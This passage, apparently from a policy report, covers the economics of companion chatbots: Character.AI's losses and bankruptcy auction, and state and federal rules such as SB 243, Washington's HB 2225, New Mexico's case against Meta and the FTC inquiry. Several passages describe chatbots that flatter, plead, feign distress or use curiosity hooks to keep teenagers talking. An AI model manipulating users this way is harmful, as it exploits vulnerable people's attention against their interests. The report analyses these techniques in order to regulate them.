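| Loss as of August 2026 | 8 to 9 |

Character.AI spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, before the ban and mostly before the first lawsuit. Even if it had matched its record monthly revenue every month, it would have lost $8.5 million a month, or about $100 million over the year, before paying salaries.

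Even if the ban and the other safeguards caused the whole fall in revenue from its peak, which is surely too pessimistic an assumption, the company would still have lost money without them. In 2026 it would have taken in $5.3 million a month and spent $9.5 million on computing and salaries, a loss of over $4 million a month before legal fees, rent and other expenses.

Losing users may even have saved the company money. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out that computing costs rise with every conversation. With 20 million monthly users in 2025, the company spent about 50 cents per user on computing each month and earned at most 27 cents. On those averages, each user who left reduced the company's losses. But the averages don't show what a particular user cost or brought in, because part of the computing bill went on training models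 and a small number of subscribers brought in much of the revenue. If many of those subscribers were teenagers, the ban would have hurt the company more.

Legal costs contributed to Character.AI's bankruptcy, as the company said, but according to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, it also said that the business was unsustainable even without them. Legal costs are a poor argument against safeguards, because the families sued over the product as it was before the ban. If Character.AI had kept 14-year-olds out of romantic role-play from the start, it would have had fewer users in 2023 but probably also fewer lawsuits in 2025.

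Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and attributed its failure to high development costs. Regulation probably made its situation worse and may have deterred investors who could have kept it going. But the company had lost money "at all times", according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the declaration, and the safeguards came late.

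In their notice to the bankruptcy court, the states warned that the company's voluntary ban on open-ended chats for minors "could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser". The states had been negotiating safety terms with the company but had not reached an agreement before it filed. They wanted any buyer to keep minors out of open-ended chats, check ages by more than a declared birth date, and maintain crisis safeguards.

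Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the first bidder was a company formed a day before it bid $10 million, and that the deal put no privacy limits on the buyer. In December, Character.AI reported a winning bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. It said the service would continue and that the buyer would not receive under-18s' accounts or data.

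### What California requires

A law binds whoever owns the company. California's Senate Bill 243, known as SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and was one of the first laws written for companion chatbots. It covers chatbots that give human-like replies, can meet a person's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts customer service bots, simple voice assistants, and video game characters that discuss only the game. Since the definition depends on what a chatbot is capable of and not on how a company markets it, a general assistant such as ChatGPT may well be covered. As enacted, the law has these main requirements:

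- **Disclosure.** If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must make clear that it is artificial.
- **Crisis protocol.** The company must have, and publish, a procedure to prevent the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The procedure must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.
- **Reminders for minors.** When the company knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours of continuing conversation to take a break and that they are not talking to a human. It must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling minors to engage in sexual conduct.
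- **Reporting.** From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made, along with their procedures.
- **Enforcement.** A person whom a violation has injured can sue for an injunction and for damages, which are their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

### Meeting a legal duty with a weak reminder

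A company can easily comply with the three-hour reminder requirement without changing what teenagers do. The law sets a minimum frequency and the general content of the message. It doesn't require a pause, a button that ends the conversation, or evidence that people stop chatting.

Three hours is also a long interval. In October 2024, a year before California passed the law, Character.AI introduced a notice that appeared after one hour, and ChatGPT's reminder for teenagers is supposed to appear after 90 minutes. Whether users see a reminder also depends on what counts as a continuing conversation. If the clock restarts with each new chat, as ChatGPT's seems to, a teenager who talks to six characters in an evening might never see one, and the company could still argue that it had complied.

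A law that requires a reminder stops a company from dropping it, but the company can still weaken it by using a retention test to choose which version to show. Suppose a company designs ten reminders that all satisfy the law. The least effective persuades 1% of the teenagers who see it to stop, the next 2%, and so on up to 10%. If the company chose at random, 5.5% of teenagers would stop on average. If it tests all ten and keeps the one that reduces use the least, 1% will stop.

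The law could also discourage companies from checking ages, because the duty to protect minors applies only when a company knows that a user is a minor. A company that never checks knows only about the users who say they are minors, who made up less than 10% of users by Character.AI's figures. Better age detection would give the company more legal duties and more teenagers to remind.

The required reports won't reveal much about whether the safeguards work. If a company makes twice as many crisis referrals as the year before, its users may be in greater distress, its software may be better at detecting distress, or it may be showing hotline numbers to more people who don't need them.

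Enforcement is likely to be stronger for the crisis protocol than for the reminders. A family whose child received dangerous advice can point to an injury, but it is much harder to prove that a missing reminder caused one.

The requirement still has some value. Every company with a covered chatbot has to provide the reminder, so none of them loses users to a competitor without one. California could also ask companies to report how many teenagers stop chatting after a reminder. Legislators could then raise the standard if teenagers were ignoring the reminders, instead of guessing at the right interval.

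### Rules on keeping people talking

Several states' chatbot laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to AiSeek's *42 state AGs move to block sale* (2026). Washington's House Bill 2225, passed in 2026, goes further than California's law in two ways. Companies must remind minors every hour that the chatbot is not human. They must also take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors, such as excessive praise meant to prolong use, discouraging breaks, and acting distressed or abandoned when the user wants to leave.

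A rule about techniques has an advantage over reminders because it applies to the chatbot's own behaviour, whereas a reminder interrupts a chatbot that may be prolonging the conversation. Such a rule is also easy to test, since a regulator could repeat De Freitas and colleagues' audit of how companion apps respond to goodbyes in a day.

The experiments also suggest how a company might get round the rule. The Washington law clearly targets appeals to guilt, such as a chatbot's claim that it exists solely for the user. But the reply that kept people talking longest, a promise of "one more thing", relies on curiosity, and a company could argue that it is ordinary conversation. Companies that replace guilt with curiosity will comply with the most explicit parts of the law and keep teenagers talking for longer.

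Proving what a company meant to do is also difficult. Written instructions like those for xAI's companions would be good evidence of purpose. But a chatbot trained on whether users kept replying, as Chai's was, can learn to flatter or plead without anyone telling it to. A rule that depends on purpose would miss much of this behaviour, so regulators would do better to look at how often it happens.

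### New Mexico's case against Meta

A court can impose more detailed safeguards on a single company than most legislatures would attempt. New Mexico's case against Meta began in 2023, when state investigators created an account for a fictitious 13-year-old girl. Gioino (2026), in *Meta's threat to quit New Mexico*, reports that adults almost immediately began sending the account images, messages and solicitations, and that investigators said none of Meta's systems intervened.

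In March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had violated New Mexico's consumer protection law 75,000 times. The penalty was $375 million, or $5,000 per violation, the most the law allows. The verdict concerned what Meta had told the public and how it treated children on its services, and it didn't require Meta to change anything.

The second phase, which began in May before a judge without a jury, dealt with changes to the products. The state asked for a long list of them. Several would directly reduce use by under-18s:

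- no infinite scroll or autoplay
- no push notifications during school or sleep hours
- a limit of 90 hours a month.

The limit comes to about three hours a day, which is less strict than it sounds. A typical Instagram user, at around 40 minutes a day, would stay well below it. The limit would mainly affect the heaviest users, who are probably the people who most need one, and would reduce Meta's retention only a little. It would also be a real limit, unlike TikTok's 60-minute prompt.

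The state's most ambitious request was that Meta's recommendation algorithms for minors optimise for what it called "integrity" instead of engagement. Most safeguards constrain a product whose teams are still trying to raise engagement, but this one would change the target. If integrity had been the target in Facebook's "bad for the world" experiment, for example, the fall in visits would not have been a reason to weaken the demotion.

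However, someone would have to define integrity as a number, and Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" shows how a target presented as good for wellbeing can go wrong. Meta would also be best placed to propose a definition, and it could choose one that its existing feed already scored well on.

The state's proposal for a Child Safety Monitor would partly address this. The court would appoint the monitor for at least five years, at Meta's expense. The monitor could investigate Meta's internal systems, publish regular reports and receive confidential reports from employees, for example when a manager overrules a safety concern. In 2020, a monitor could have seen Instagram's growth forecast on private accounts, which instead came out years later in a lawsuit. But a monitor who only checked whether each required feature existed would learn little, so the role would need people who can interpret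 A/B tests.

Some of the state's requests involved trade-offs other than lost engagement. The state wanted Meta to stop providing users under 18 with end-to-end encryption, which prevents even Meta from reading their messages. Meta's employees had estimated that encrypting Messenger would affect the company's ability to report about 7.5 million cases of child sexual abuse material. But encryption also protects teenagers from people who might intercept their messages.

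The judge's eventual order included a requirement to keep minors out of romantic chats with Meta's AI characters, and Meta said it would appeal.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demand for records

Regulators can also ask to see a company's tests before deciding what to require. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to hand over information about their companion chatbots. The commission used its section 6(b) power, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

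The commission asked how the companies make money from user engagement, how they measure and test for harm before and after releasing a chatbot, and how they approve characters. Full answers would show, for example, whether anyone had tested Character.AI's hourly notice or what xAI did with "user active seconds".

Such inquiries tend to be slow. The commission sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. Chatbot companies may have replaced every model they described by the time a comparable report appears. The commission also does not have to publish what each company told it, and companies can ask it to keep commercial information confidential.

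The request may have had an effect long before any report. Character.AI announced its ban seven weeks later and cited regulators' inquiries as one reason. It didn't single out the commission, and state attorneys general were also investigating the company. Still, a company that has to explain its treatment of teenagers in writing has a good reason to improve it first.

### Objections from companies and on grounds of free speech

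Companies object that broad rules would ban useful products. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, accepted a version of this argument in October 2025, when he signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. The vetoed bill would have kept from children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of various harms, including optimising engagement at the expense of safety. Newsom feared that this could amount to a total ban for minors, a reasonable concern because it is hard to guarantee that a language model will never do something. Sixteen days after the veto, however, Character.AI announced its own ban on open-ended chats for minors, though teenagers could still use the service in other ways.

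Meta made a stronger version of the objection in New Mexico. It called the state's demands "technically impractical" and said it might have to withdraw Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp from the state. Raúl Torrez, the attorney general, called this a "PR stunt" and said Meta had redesigned its products before to keep access to markets. Both could be partly right. Meta can turn off autoplay, but no company can reliably block every child under 13 without also checking the ages of adults, which would reduce their privacy.

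Meta also complained that the state had singled it out even though teenagers use hundreds of other apps. This is a better objection to a court order than to a law. An order binds only the defendant, so teenagers who dislike Instagram's new limits can move to a service without them. A law such as SB 243 applies to every company whose chatbot fits its definition. The objection therefore supports general rules, which companies often oppose too.

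The free-speech objection is that a state may not dictate what a company's product tells people. Character.AI raised it when Sewell Setzer's mother sued, arguing that users have a right to receive what its characters write. In May 2025 the federal judge, Anne Conway, declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case won't resolve the question.

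A ruling on social media suggests where the legal limits may lie. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's law on addictive feeds stand for the time being, but blocked the provision hiding like counts from minors by default because that provision restricted particular content. Less than a year later, Meta agreed in its settlement with the states to hide those counts anyway.

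A rule requiring a short notice that the user is talking to a machine is probably the easiest chatbot rule to defend in court, since American courts have long allowed states to require plain factual disclosures. Requiring advice to take a break is a little harder to defend because the advice is an opinion, and banning excessive praise is harder still because the ban concerns the content of the replies. States can answer that they are regulating how a product treats children, as they do with other products, and that a chatbot that pleads with a 13-year-old isn't expressing anybody's opinion. If courts reject that answer, legislators will have reason to prefer notices to restrictions on behaviour, and the safeguards that survive a legal challenge will tend to be the ones users can most easily ignore.
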